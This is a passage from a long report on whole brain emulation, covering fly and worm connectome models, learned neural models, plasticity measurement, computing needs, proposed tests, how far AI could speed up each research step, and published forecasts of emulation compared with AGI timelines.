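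*The digital sphinx*, a paper reviewed at the journal *eLife*, describes a deliberately absurd model that uses a worm's brain to control a fly's body. After reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, this model also moves convincingly. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence that the right brain is in control. Eon could have addressed this concern by showing that the behaviour broke down when the connectome was scrambled and the controllers were left unchanged. Its account doesn't report such a test.

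### The male fly and the September demos

The connectome behind Shiu's model covers only the brain. In September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a connectome of a male fly that also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), the connectome contains 166,700 neurons and took ten years to produce, with 44 person-years of work spent on proofreading. Modellers can now follow signals from the brain through the nerve cord, whereas Eon had to skip from the brain straight to the controllers.

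Two days later, a graduate student had a version of it flying in the video game *Minecraft*, helped only by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other programmers soon connected fly brains to games and robots. The wiring data is small enough to ship with a game. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that one Minecraft project stores more than six million connections in 46.6 megabytes.

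These demos are poor evidence of emulation. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others.

They do show how quickly people can now turn a connectome into a running program. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how an amateur with no neuroscience training reproduced part of Eon's fly in about three days, even before the male connectome came out. His simulated fly hop-shuffled forwards for five seconds and turned slightly left. AI can clearly speed up the programming, but programming didn't hold up the work on the worm. Modellers still need measurements of how neurons behave, and experiments to check their models against.

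### Learning the model from data

No one has a connectome of a whole mouse brain, so mouse modellers can't simply copy Shiu's approach. Some build detailed models of small regions. Asimov Press mentions a model of a 50,000-neuron column in the visual cortex. Others train a neural network to predict recorded neural activity, without modelling the wiring.

Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a prominent example in *Nature* in 2025. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching videos, and trained a network to predict the responses. The network needed little extra data to adapt to a new mouse, and it also predicted responses to kinds of image that weren't in its training videos, such as noise patterns. This shows that learned models don't always fail in new situations. But the model covers only the visual cortex, and it doesn't predict what the mouse does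 next.

The essayist Gwern proposes taking this approach much further in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. An AUNN is a neural network that learns to reproduce the data that belongs at a given address. Gwern writes that brain data is plentiful but badly scattered. The electrical recording of one neuron comes from one mouse, the brain-wave recording from another and the connectome slices from a third, and some regions have almost no data. He suggests dividing the brain into modules and training a network to predict all the available data for each module and individual. The modules would exchange signals and would also learn to reproduce whole-brain measurements such as brain waves or scans. Researchers could later replace individual modules with more realistic models.

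If this worked, it could greatly reduce the scanning needed. Human brains have a lot in common, so a model trained on many people might already contain most of what it needed to represent a new person's brain. Technicians would then scan only the regions that best distinguish that person from everyone else, continuing until the budget ran out. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train on the whole-brain measurements, and he reports no experiments.

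The "lo-fi" mouse upload, in which neural networks would learn to imitate recorded mice, relies on a similar idea. Both proposals would benefit directly from better machine learning. If either works, AI could shorten the modelling step far more than it could by helping people write code.

The main objection is that such a model may match the data for the wrong reasons. In the example with neurons A, B and C, training could settle on any pair of strengths that adds up to 4, and nobody would notice until A fired without B. Brain waves and personality tests constrain a model much less than recordings of single neurons do, so Gwern's modules could be wrong in far more ways. His plan to scan only some regions also assumes memories are concentrated in them. If memories are spread across the cortex, the model would fill the gaps with plausible guesses, and the result would be a simulation of the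 person.

Learning can also take a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead at best. Their results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take roughly 30 times as much data, or around 8,400 worms.

Perturbing neurons seems to help in building models. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. In some pairs, they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. Whenever they trained their network on a male with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit, so the network had to learn what each type contributes. They never trained it on neural activity, but its units' responses had a 35% correlation with those of real neurons. This is far from an emulation, but better than one might expect from training on behaviour alone.

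Another option is to keep the wiring fixed and learn only the unknown parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues did this for about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They trained the network to detect motion in film clips, and it developed many of the known responses of real neurons. It did much worse when they gave it the wrong wiring or the wrong signs for its connections. MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete told the McGovern Institute that work of this kind shows promise, but the challenge is to do it for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Lappalainen's team could train their network on motion detection because they knew the visual system does this, but a team modelling a region with no known purpose wouldn't know what to train the model for.

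### Models that can't learn

Nearly all of these models keep their synapses fixed while they run, so they can't reproduce how an animal gets used to a repeated stimulus or remembers where it last found food. Their behaviour should diverge from the animal's as the animal learns, even if every synapse starts at the right strength.

Modellers know how to add learning to a simulation. One common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and weakens it when the order is reversed. It is harder to find out which rule each type of synapse follows, how fast the rule acts, and which chemicals switch it on. A scan can't reveal this directly, because it shows only the results of learning, and very different rules could have produced them. According to Asterisk, learning also changes the neurons themselves, including the threshold at which they fire.

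A wrong rule for how synapses change could be worse than no rule. Suppose an error in the rule makes a synapse an extra 0.1% too strong each minute, and these errors compound. The synapse would be only 6% too strong after an hour, which might not matter, but it would be more than four times its proper strength after a day. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses within bounds, but modellers would have to reproduce those too. So a model can look excellent in a one-minute video and still be useless for emulating an animal over its lifetime.

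To learn the rules by which experience changes synapses, researchers have to measure the same synapses before and after an experience, which requires living tissue and often a long wait. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no substantial dataset of this kind exists for larval zebrafish. Flies would be a good place to start because they have stable adult brains and measurable memories. For example, a male courts less after a female rejects him.

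### Running a model the size of a human brain

A team at Fudan University in China carried out the 2024 run that used 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, which takes about ten hours at 1/120 of real speed. According to Asimov Press, the wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, "at a resolution one million times coarser than the width of a single cell". This must refer to volume, since a one-millimetre cube is about 100 times as wide as a typical cell body and has a million times the volume.

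The model also averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. It was a valuable test of hardware and software, but it couldn't have reproduced anyone's memories, because MRI is far too coarse to show synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory and between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per second. Their example of a current processor has 288 gigabytes of memory and can do roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives these totals for models that run in real time:

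| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |
| Processors needed to hold the model | 4–8 | 4,500–9,000 |
| Processors needed for the calculations | 1–3 | 260–3,400 |

The figures in the human column could be too low because they assume that a human neuron needs no more than a mouse neuron does. In both cases, memory requires more processors than calculation does. Simulating learning would widen that gap. With 3,000–6,000 synapses per neuron in a human brain, storing one extra four-byte number for each synapse would add 1,000–2,000 terabytes, and a realistic learning rule might need several numbers per synapse.

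AI companies already run clusters with far more than 9,000 processors, so the amount of hardware is not a serious obstacle, but moving data between processors could be. Each spike has to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them on other processors, and a processor waiting for spikes can't continue its calculations. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammal brains.

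Slower models also take longer to test. At Fudan's speed, checking whether a model remembers something from the day before would take four months.

### What would count as a passed test

There is no agreed standard for a successful emulation. Jeffrey Brown, another MIT researcher, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. Carboncopies, Koene's foundation, responded to the Eon episode with *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, which calls for clear success criteria and ways of measuring them. Eon says it is drafting its own framework.

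In a convincing test of a fly model, the modellers might publish their program and make no further changes to it. Another lab would then silence or activate neurons that weren't used to fit the model, and record the resulting brain activity and behaviour. The model would pass if its predictions differed from a real fly's results by no more than two real flies differ from each other. This test adapts Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

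The modellers should also run the same body with a scrambled connectome. If the scrambled version does nearly as well, the behaviour is coming from the controllers rather than the wiring. The test should last for hours and include learning, so that a model unable to change with experience fails. Researchers could put the virtual fly through the same courtship rejection as live males and check whether it stops courting at the same rate and for as long.

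Flies also allow a simple test of personal emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical flies have individual habits that persist for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. Researchers could measure this preference in 50 flies, scan their brains, and ask a team that hasn't seen the measurements to predict each fly's preference from its emulation. If the team couldn't tell left-turners from right-turners, there would be little reason to expect a human emulation to preserve someone's personality.

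No existing model has passed a test like this, although Shiu's has passed part of the first one for two circuits. A fly or worm model that passed all of it would settle many of the doubts about whether emulation is possible. It wouldn't solve the problem that people modelling human brains won't have recordings of every neuron. The best way to prepare for that would be a blind test in mice. One lab would record a mouse's brain activity and keep the data secret, and another would try to predict the recordings from the preserved brain alone.

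## How much automated research could speed up the whole cycle

The date of the first emulation depends on how long one research cycle takes and how many times researchers have to repeat it after failed tests. AI has already made tracing neurons much faster, but how much this shortens the cycle depends on how long the other steps take.

### Which tasks AI can take over first

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple ranks the work by how soon he expects AI to speed it up, starting with the easiest:

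1. Image analysis. He says this has already happened, and dates it to 2017, when deep learning began to speed up the conversion of raw images into connectomes.
2. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome. In 2023 he thought this needed "a bit more structure" than deep learning usually offers, but wasn't far off.
3. Adaptive microscopy, to get more information from fewer electrons or photons.
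4. Engineering the microscopes and the machines that slice and prepare tissue.
5. Planning how to manufacture the microscopes cheaply, and handling breakdowns, repairs and spare parts.

The list runs from work on a computer to work in a factory. A program can try a thousand changes to a model overnight and score each one, but someone has to build a new microscope before testing it. Dalrymple means the list as a timeline, and he expects that a friendly superintelligence could speed up all of the work. But he thinks the fifth item needs AI close to superintelligence, so that speedup would do little to help emulation arrive before AGI.

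The list also leaves out biological work, such as growing neurons, keeping animals and waiting for them to learn. Another participant in the dialogue says that building physical equipment, running experiments and working out what you are missing all limit the pace of research.

### When a test fails

Sandberg says good AI assistants would let him check the simulator, the scan and the biological data faster, and run many of these checks at once. One assistant might rerun the simulation with smaller time steps while a second retraces the neurons near the fault and a third looks for errors in the original recordings.

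If the checks find no problems, the team has probably failed to measure something that matters, and more checking of the same data won't reveal what it is. Sandberg thinks that choosing what to measure next takes a deep understanding of the field and a sense of what is plausible, and that this would be easier with AI but still tricky.

In Byrnes's example of taste aversion, an AI system could detect from the recordings that the same input produced different responses, and might even infer that the hidden cause changes over hours. But it couldn't identify the molecules responsible from those recordings. Someone would have to guess candidates and then stain fresh tissue for them.

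A participant in the dialogue suggests borrowing a method from physics. Physicists can sometimes use a system's large-scale behaviour to estimate how many independent ways it can vary, without seeing its parts. Neuroscientists could similarly try to estimate how many variables a model lacks, though the participant thinks few do this. With such an estimate, a team would at least know when to stop adjusting the model and go back to the laboratory.

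Sandberg wants the data to rule out wrong explanations as well as wrong parameters, and in 2023 he said that AI agents short of AGI had not yet proved useful for this. Without such data, he fears "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a good fit hides a wrong model and the team has no idea what to study next.

A later experiment by Google researchers bears directly on his worry. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva. Its circuits are software, so they knew exactly how its neurons were connected. They recorded 36 units in the circuit that makes the fish swim and turn in response to moving stripes, collecting 400 seconds of activity at 1,000 readings per second. The stripes moved in four patterns. A language model then wrote hundreds of programs to predict the activity, revising earlier programs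 based on their scores. The researchers used three of the patterns to develop and score the programs and kept the fourth for a final test.

On the three familiar patterns, the best program's error was a little over a tenth that of standard forecasting methods. On the fourth, its accuracy fell sharply. In the simulated fish, one layer of neurons gets its input from an earlier layer. When the researchers inspected the program, they found that it had mostly replaced that input with connections between neurons in the later layer, and those connections don't exist in the fish. A team that looked only at the prediction scores would have chosen a model with the wrong wiring.

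The researchers repeated the search with a map showing which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited their targets. The error in the best model's connections fell to less than a thirtieth of what it had been. The model also did much better on the fourth pattern and identified which connections were excitatory.

This result supports combining a connectome with recordings, because the map ruled out wrong models that the recordings alone could not. But the test was easy. The circuit was tiny, the data had no noise, and the researchers could see every unit and gave the search hints about how the circuit's layers were organised.

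Lueckmann and colleagues found another problem when they scored the true circuit without giving it the fish's visual input. It did worse than a rule that predicted activity would stay at its recent average, because the true circuit goes quiet without input while the rule predicts continued activity. If a benchmark leaves out what the animal senses, an AI system that searches for the highest score may move away from the correct model, and faster searching would make this worse.

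One participant in the 2023 dialogue is more optimistic about the hard question of what is missing. They argue that if researchers face it a few times a week, automating the rest of the work might let them face it a few times a day, and they would still make much faster progress. This argument is convincing for something like the simulated fish, where a round of work can take hours. It is less convincing when each new idea requires another brain scan, because the team could wait months to find out whether the idea was right.

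### How much faster a cycle could get

If the steps happen one after another, the length of a cycle is the sum of each step's original time t divided by its speed-up s:

cycle time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + t₄/s₄ + t₅/s₅

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works, and nobody has measured a full cycle for any brain. The example cycle takes 100 weeks, most of them spent interpreting the images. In the second column of figures, AI makes interpreting 100 times faster and modelling ten times faster.

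| Step | Original (weeks) | Faster interpreting and modelling | Instant interpreting and modelling | Instant, with four times the microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Scanning | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Interpreting | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Modelling | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 36.1 | 35 | 20 |
| Overall speed-up | – | 2.8 times | 2.86 times | 5 times |

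Speeding up the longest step a hundredfold makes the whole cycle less than three times faster. After that, even perfect software would save only another 1.1 weeks, while quadrupling the number of microscopes would save 15 weeks.

Real projects can overlap some steps, for example by tracing the first images while the microscopes are still producing the rest. If scanning and interpreting overlapped completely in this example, the original cycle would take 80 weeks and the faster one 35.5. AI would then speed up the cycle only 2.25 times, because much of the time it saved on interpreting would be spent waiting for the microscopes.

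Reducing the number of cycles can matter as much as shortening them. Ten cycles of 100 weeks take about 19 years. If AI cuts each cycle to 36.1 weeks, ten take about seven years. If the team instead avoids six failures and needs only four cycles at the original speed, it finishes in under eight years. With both improvements, it would need less than three. A team could save more time by discovering from a small sample that it was missing an important label, before scanning a whole brain, than by using any tracing software.

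According to the dialogue, a team that starts early to save time will probably have to redo a lot of work, while a slow and careful team pays salaries and running costs for longer.

Some failures take much less time to fix than others. If the fault is in the model, researchers need to repeat only the modelling and testing, which takes 15 weeks in the example. Making modelling ten times faster cuts this to 10.5 weeks, because testing still takes ten. Computers can speed up tests that compare predictions with stored recordings, but they can do little to speed up tests that require waiting a month to see what a live animal remembers.

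### Ways round slow experiments

Researchers could avoid some slow experiments by practising on artificial brains. Sandberg calls his version the "neural pretty-printer". It would work like this:

1. Start with an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation.
2. Convert it into a network of realistic neurons, using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels produce electrical pulses.
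3. Arrange those neurons in three dimensions, as if they were real tissue.
4. Generate the images that a microscope would produce from that tissue.
5. Give the images to the software that reconstructs brains, and compare its answer with the original network.

The team would know the right answer at every step, so it could see where the process went wrong. Before buying a microscope, it could blur the images or remove a molecular label and check whether the reconstruction still worked. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, a group estimated that the project would cost $750,000 over six months. Its members expected trouble fitting the neurons together without overlaps and simulating their physical interactions. Another group proposed deleting information from artificial networks to see how much of their function it could recover. It thought one imaging researcher and one machine learning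 engineer could start within months.

Koene's foundation, Carboncopies, is working on a similar project called the Brain Emulation Challenge. It generates artificial brains and matching data that other researchers can use to check their reconstruction methods. The foundation says no real animal can serve this purpose, because researchers don't fully understand the circuits of any standard reference brain, and barely understand the worm's. It hopes the challenge will help emulation as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helped computer vision by giving researchers a common way to measure their progress.

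Artificial brains are seriously limited as tests because they contain only the mechanisms their makers know about. If real neurons use an undiscovered signal, the artificial ones won't have it, and a method that misses the signal will still get a perfect score. These tests are therefore good for finding faults in the simulator or the scan, but they can't reveal that a method fails to measure an unknown signal.

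Organoids are small clumps of real human brain tissue grown from stem cells, so they don't have this weakness. A team could record all the neurons in an organoid while it was alive, then fix and scan it, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduced the recordings. That is impossible with a whole human brain. The participants in the dialogue expected that a laboratory could put many organoids through this process quickly, but in 2023 they didn't know of anyone trying to emulate one.

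Researchers can test whether a worm remembers where it found food, but an organoid has no behaviour to check. One participant suggests engineering organoids with glowing synapses to make them easier to scan. Another worries that this would defeat the purpose, which is to practise for unmodified human brains.

Living neurons also take time to grow. They need one to three months to mature, depending on the type, before they have working synapses that can change with experience. The plasticity measurements described earlier would all have to wait for this, because they use neurons grown in small wells. Fixing kills the cells, so each measurement captures only one moment. Growing the cells might cost $10–30 per measurement, and reading them out would take 15–60 minutes on a microscope, for a total of perhaps $30–100. A programme lasting about a year might then look like this:

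| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated culture systems | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | about $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

These figures are rough, and an AI model produced most of them. The bigger uncertainty is which row applies. Researchers might need only a million measurements if they can study each type of neuron separately, but 100 million or more if the rules depend on which types are connected to each other.

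A team with more money can buy more wells, but it can't make the neurons grow faster. If each batch took two months to grow and one month to measure, a team that waited for each result before planning the next batch could learn from only four batches a year. AI could reduce the number of batches needed by choosing more informative experiments.

Simulating the molecules would avoid the wait, but at today's prices it costs far more than measuring them. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse often sits. Tracking about 1,000 molecules took roughly 2,400 hours of processor time. A simulated plasticity experiment would have to cover minutes or hours and include many more kinds of molecule. Even if programmers adapted the software for graphics processors, each simulated measurement might cost between $20,000 and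 $2 million, or 200 to 67,000 times as much as a real one.

A simulation records every molecule throughout, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. Simulation would still be 2 to 6,700 times as expensive for the same information. It could become the better option if AI found much more efficient ways to run it, since researchers have no equivalent way to speed up a neuron's growth. But like an artificial brain, a molecular simulation leaves out whatever its makers don't know about.

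### What AI has achieved in software and in the laboratory

The best evidence that AI can speed up research comes from software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ERA, whose method was used in the program that searched for models of the simulated fish. ERA needs a problem, some data and a way to score the answers. A language model writes a program, and a computer runs and scores it. ERA then picks a program to revise, favouring those with high scores but also returning to ones it has explored less. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 attempts.

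The team tested ERA on six scientific problems. One was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories without mistaking differences between laboratories for differences between cells. Of the 87 programs ERA produced for this, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. Another problem was to predict COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, and 14 of ERA's strategies beat the official combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. That comparison used past data from a three-week period, so ERA wasn't making live forecasts.

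ERA also reached expert level on ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark. This is direct evidence about the modelling step, though the benchmark measures how well a model predicts, not whether it has the right wiring.

Aygün and colleagues say that ERA cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. A cut from a month to a day is a 30-fold speed-up. In the invented cycle above, speeding up modelling 30-fold instead of tenfold would save about two more days out of 36 weeks.

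The single-cell results also hint that AI is weaker at proposing new ideas than at combining existing methods. Of the 55 programs that combined two existing methods, 29 beat the leaderboard, compared with only one of the 12 based on ideas from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes new hypotheses. This is a small sample from one problem, and newer models may do better. But working out what an emulation is missing seems more like proposing a new idea than combining two old ones. Aygün and colleagues also distinguish improving a predictive model from making a scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

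Software like this also needs data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can record neural activity, counting both the number of neurons and how often they read each one, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling roughly every two and a half years. But datasets that combine recordings and wiring from the same animal, which helped so much with the simulated fish, remain extremely rare.

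There is less evidence from laboratories. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using ChatGPT to write control programs for two set-ups, a single-pixel camera and a system that maps the electric current that light produces in a sample. Microscope builders need this kind of code too, so AI is already helping with part of the fourth task on Dalrymple's list, though someone still has to make and align the optics.

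*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews AI systems that carry out experiments. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to literature searches, code and automated laboratory equipment. ChemCrow, a language model with 18 chemistry tools, planned and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. The review concludes that such systems can automate parts of the cycle from designing an experiment to analysing its results, as long as the equipment and task are narrow. It also warns that laboratory machines that work well together may handle only a few physical tasks, while more dexterous equipment may be hard to connect to an AI agent.

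A-Lab, one of the best-known automated laboratories, combined robots with machine learning to make inorganic materials. In January 2026, its researchers published a correction to their claims about the novelty of the materials and the outcomes of the syntheses. The review therefore cites A-Lab as an example of successful integration and doesn't rely on its count of new materials. An emulation project would need to be at least as careful about automated results, because errors in the laboratory's analysis would reach the modellers.

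*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a February 2026 preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues about a laboratory in which GPT-5 worked on the cost and yield of making proteins without living cells. Such experiments suit automation because the results are easy to measure and nothing has to grow between rounds. Improving the recipe for an expansion gel or a stain is a fairly similar problem, so AI might well shorten the development of scanning methods. The same approach seems much less likely to speed up a test of whether a mouse and its emulation share a memory.

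This evidence suggests a large speed-up for programming and data analysis and a smaller one for chemistry experiments that a machine can repeat and score. None of these automated laboratories prepares whole brains or tests emulations, so no one has yet measured how much AI would speed up those steps.

### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that including overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software probably wouldn't bring the total above 5,000. They point out that in such a small field, one person joining or leaving can make a real difference.

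If AI systems did the programming and analysis of another 500 specialists, the field would in effect double in size for that work, though it wouldn't have any more microscopes or animals. Some problems may have lasted so long mainly because hardly anyone was working on them. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2023 dialogue, thinks low investment and a shortage of people partly explain why the worm has taken so long.

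Spending aimed specifically at emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, a million plasticity measurements would use up several years of the field's budget. Participants at the Foresight Institute's workshop blamed the low funding on funders' preference for short-term goals and universities' reluctance to support risky work. They also said that many neuroscientists associate emulation with science fiction, and that the billion-dollar Human Brain Project had damaged the field's credibility.

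Academic laboratories may not suit much of this work. Workshop participants saw emulation as an expensive engineering project that would need a fairly large organisation with shared goals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend start-ups and focused research organisations (teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset) with reliable long-term funding.

Dalrymple would do much the same. Asked how he would start spending a billion dollars, he lists ten projects, including two ways of labelling membrane proteins, an X-ray beamline dedicated to brains, a supply of organoids with many types of human neuron, robotic assembly lines for microscopes, and finishing the worm emulation. Only one of the ten, predicting a brain's activity from its scanned structure, is mainly machine learning. Most of the money would go to physical work that AI can't yet do.

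A field with a small budget can still afford some of the work that prevents wasted cycles. The neural pretty-printer would cost $750,000, less than 1% of the cost of a million plasticity measurements, and it could show which scanning methods fail before anyone pays to use them on a real brain.

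## Forecasts of emulation compared with forecasts of AGI

Published forecasts of the first human brain emulation range from 2028 to about 2125, while prominent forecasts of AGI range from 2028 to 2050. Some of the emulation forecasts are for a program that behaves like a typical human brain, and others are for a copy of one person with their memories intact. Hardly any of the emulation forecasters estimated how much AI would speed up the research.

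### Early views of the order

The Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called MIRI, published a report on a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, cites the report for the view that neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

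One commenter disagreed, arguing that someone with emulated neurons is about as far from brain-like AI as someone with transistors is from ordinary AI. Another replied that neurons are already optimised for producing intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that people will be able to simulate its simpler parts before the whole. The reply is fairly convincing, and it is a precursor to the later worry that AI developers will exploit partial emulations.

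The workshop's participants also thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. Mainly for that reason, their best guess was that people should not speed up that work, though they admitted that their way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a more recent explainer, also expects neuromorphic AGI to come first. It notes that Hanson, as of 2024, expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. Because his forecast covers only cheap AGI, an AGI that cost more to run than a human worker could arrive first without proving him wrong.

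In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation, meaning a model of a whole human brain with its thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact, would arrive by 2063. They described four plausible scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve emulation and use it fairly cooperatively. One of their two biggest uncertainties was whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain. Most current plans involve scanning a preserved brain instead, so this forecast depends partly on a technology that an emulation project may not need.

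### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The most explicit forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Each run of Sandberg's model goes like this:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and each level implies a certain amount of computing power.
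2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Draw a curve for future computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough power to run one emulation in real time.
4. Draw a date within 30 years of 2014 for the start of serious research on brain-scale scanning.
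5. Add the time that scanning takes to succeed, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. If the draw is negative, drop the minus sign.
6. Add the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This also counts from the start date, but has a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation then arrives when the last of the three is ready:

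arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run, research starts in 2024, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware is ready in 2048. Scanning would be ready in 2036 and neuroscience in 2059, so emulation would arrive in 2059. If AI halved the time for neuroscience, that part would be ready in 2041 or 2042, but emulation would still have to wait until 2048 for the hardware.

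Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those that succeeded, the median arrival date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of scenarios, computers never became powerful enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40% rather than 50%.

With an older set of data on computing prices, the median date among successful scenarios shifted to 2059, but 51% of scenarios never succeeded, so the overall chance of emulation by that date was about 25%. The change in price data also made neuroscience the most common bottleneck, meaning the technology that most often arrived last.

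The model also leaves out some important connections. In the model, scanning and neuroscience share a start date, but progress in one doesn't speed up the other. An emulation that needs finer detail requires a more powerful computer but takes no longer to scan, and AI doesn't speed up any of the research.

Some of the assumptions now look too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Sandberg required the emulation to run in real time, and he notes that a project that accepted a slower one could finish earlier. This report counts a slow emulation as an arrival, and simple models of a human brain already fit on existing computer clusters, so the hardware dates may be too late. But 12 of the 30 possible start years for brain-scale research have passed, and no one has begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain. Sandberg says to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because they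 mostly combine his own guesses.

His results suggest that how much warning people would have depends on whether hardware or neuroscience arrives last. If hardware does, emulations of small animals will already work, so people will be able to see human emulation coming. If neuroscience does, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

### The 2023 workshop

In May 2023, Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for two days to discuss whether people could speed up emulation enough to make AGI safer. The organisers wrote that this would work only if AGI wasn't extremely close. Thiergart told the workshop that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI arrives from ten years to five.

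McIntyre discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. His reasoning relied heavily on AI. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he suggested that transformers could learn the brain's structure as they had learned the structure of language. He wanted to practise on simpler brains first, using a pipeline in which software could trace errors in the final result back to every earlier stage and correct them. As of October 2026, no one has faithfully emulated even a fly's whole brain, so meeting his date would require getting from that point to a human brain in about two years.

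Dalrymple titled his talk *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* quotes him as calling his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that "might work to get human uploads before 2040", or possibly sooner with unlimited funding. He didn't give a probability. If AGI arrived ten years after the talk and the plan succeeded in 2039, emulation would come about six years after AGI.

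Funding has been far from unlimited. The workshop's three winning projects received a total of $6,000, and the whole field probably spends tens of millions of dollars a year. Jacob Cannell, another speaker, argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI. If he is right, investors have little reason to provide Dalrymple's budget while they expect AGI to be cheaper.

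Hanson told the workshop that an age of emulations could begin "in the next century". If he meant the next hundred years, his claim is compatible with almost every forecast of emulation.

### From fly to human by the late 2040s

In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that worked, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He based these estimates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts.

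Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. That would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals.

His human budget assumes that wiring maps become much cheaper. He extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. A total budget of $30 billion would allow at most about 35 cents per neuron for the map. Proofreading a mouse neuron now costs about $1,000, and that cost would have to halve roughly every two years to reach 35 cents by 2048. Between the worm connectome of 1986 and recent work on flies and fish, the cost per neuron halved about every five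 years.

But PATHFINDER may have provided several of those halvings at once. If its estimated 84-fold saving carried over to human tissue, proofreading would cost about $12 per neuron, and halving the cost every four years or so would be enough. That would make the late 2040s a plausible target for the map.

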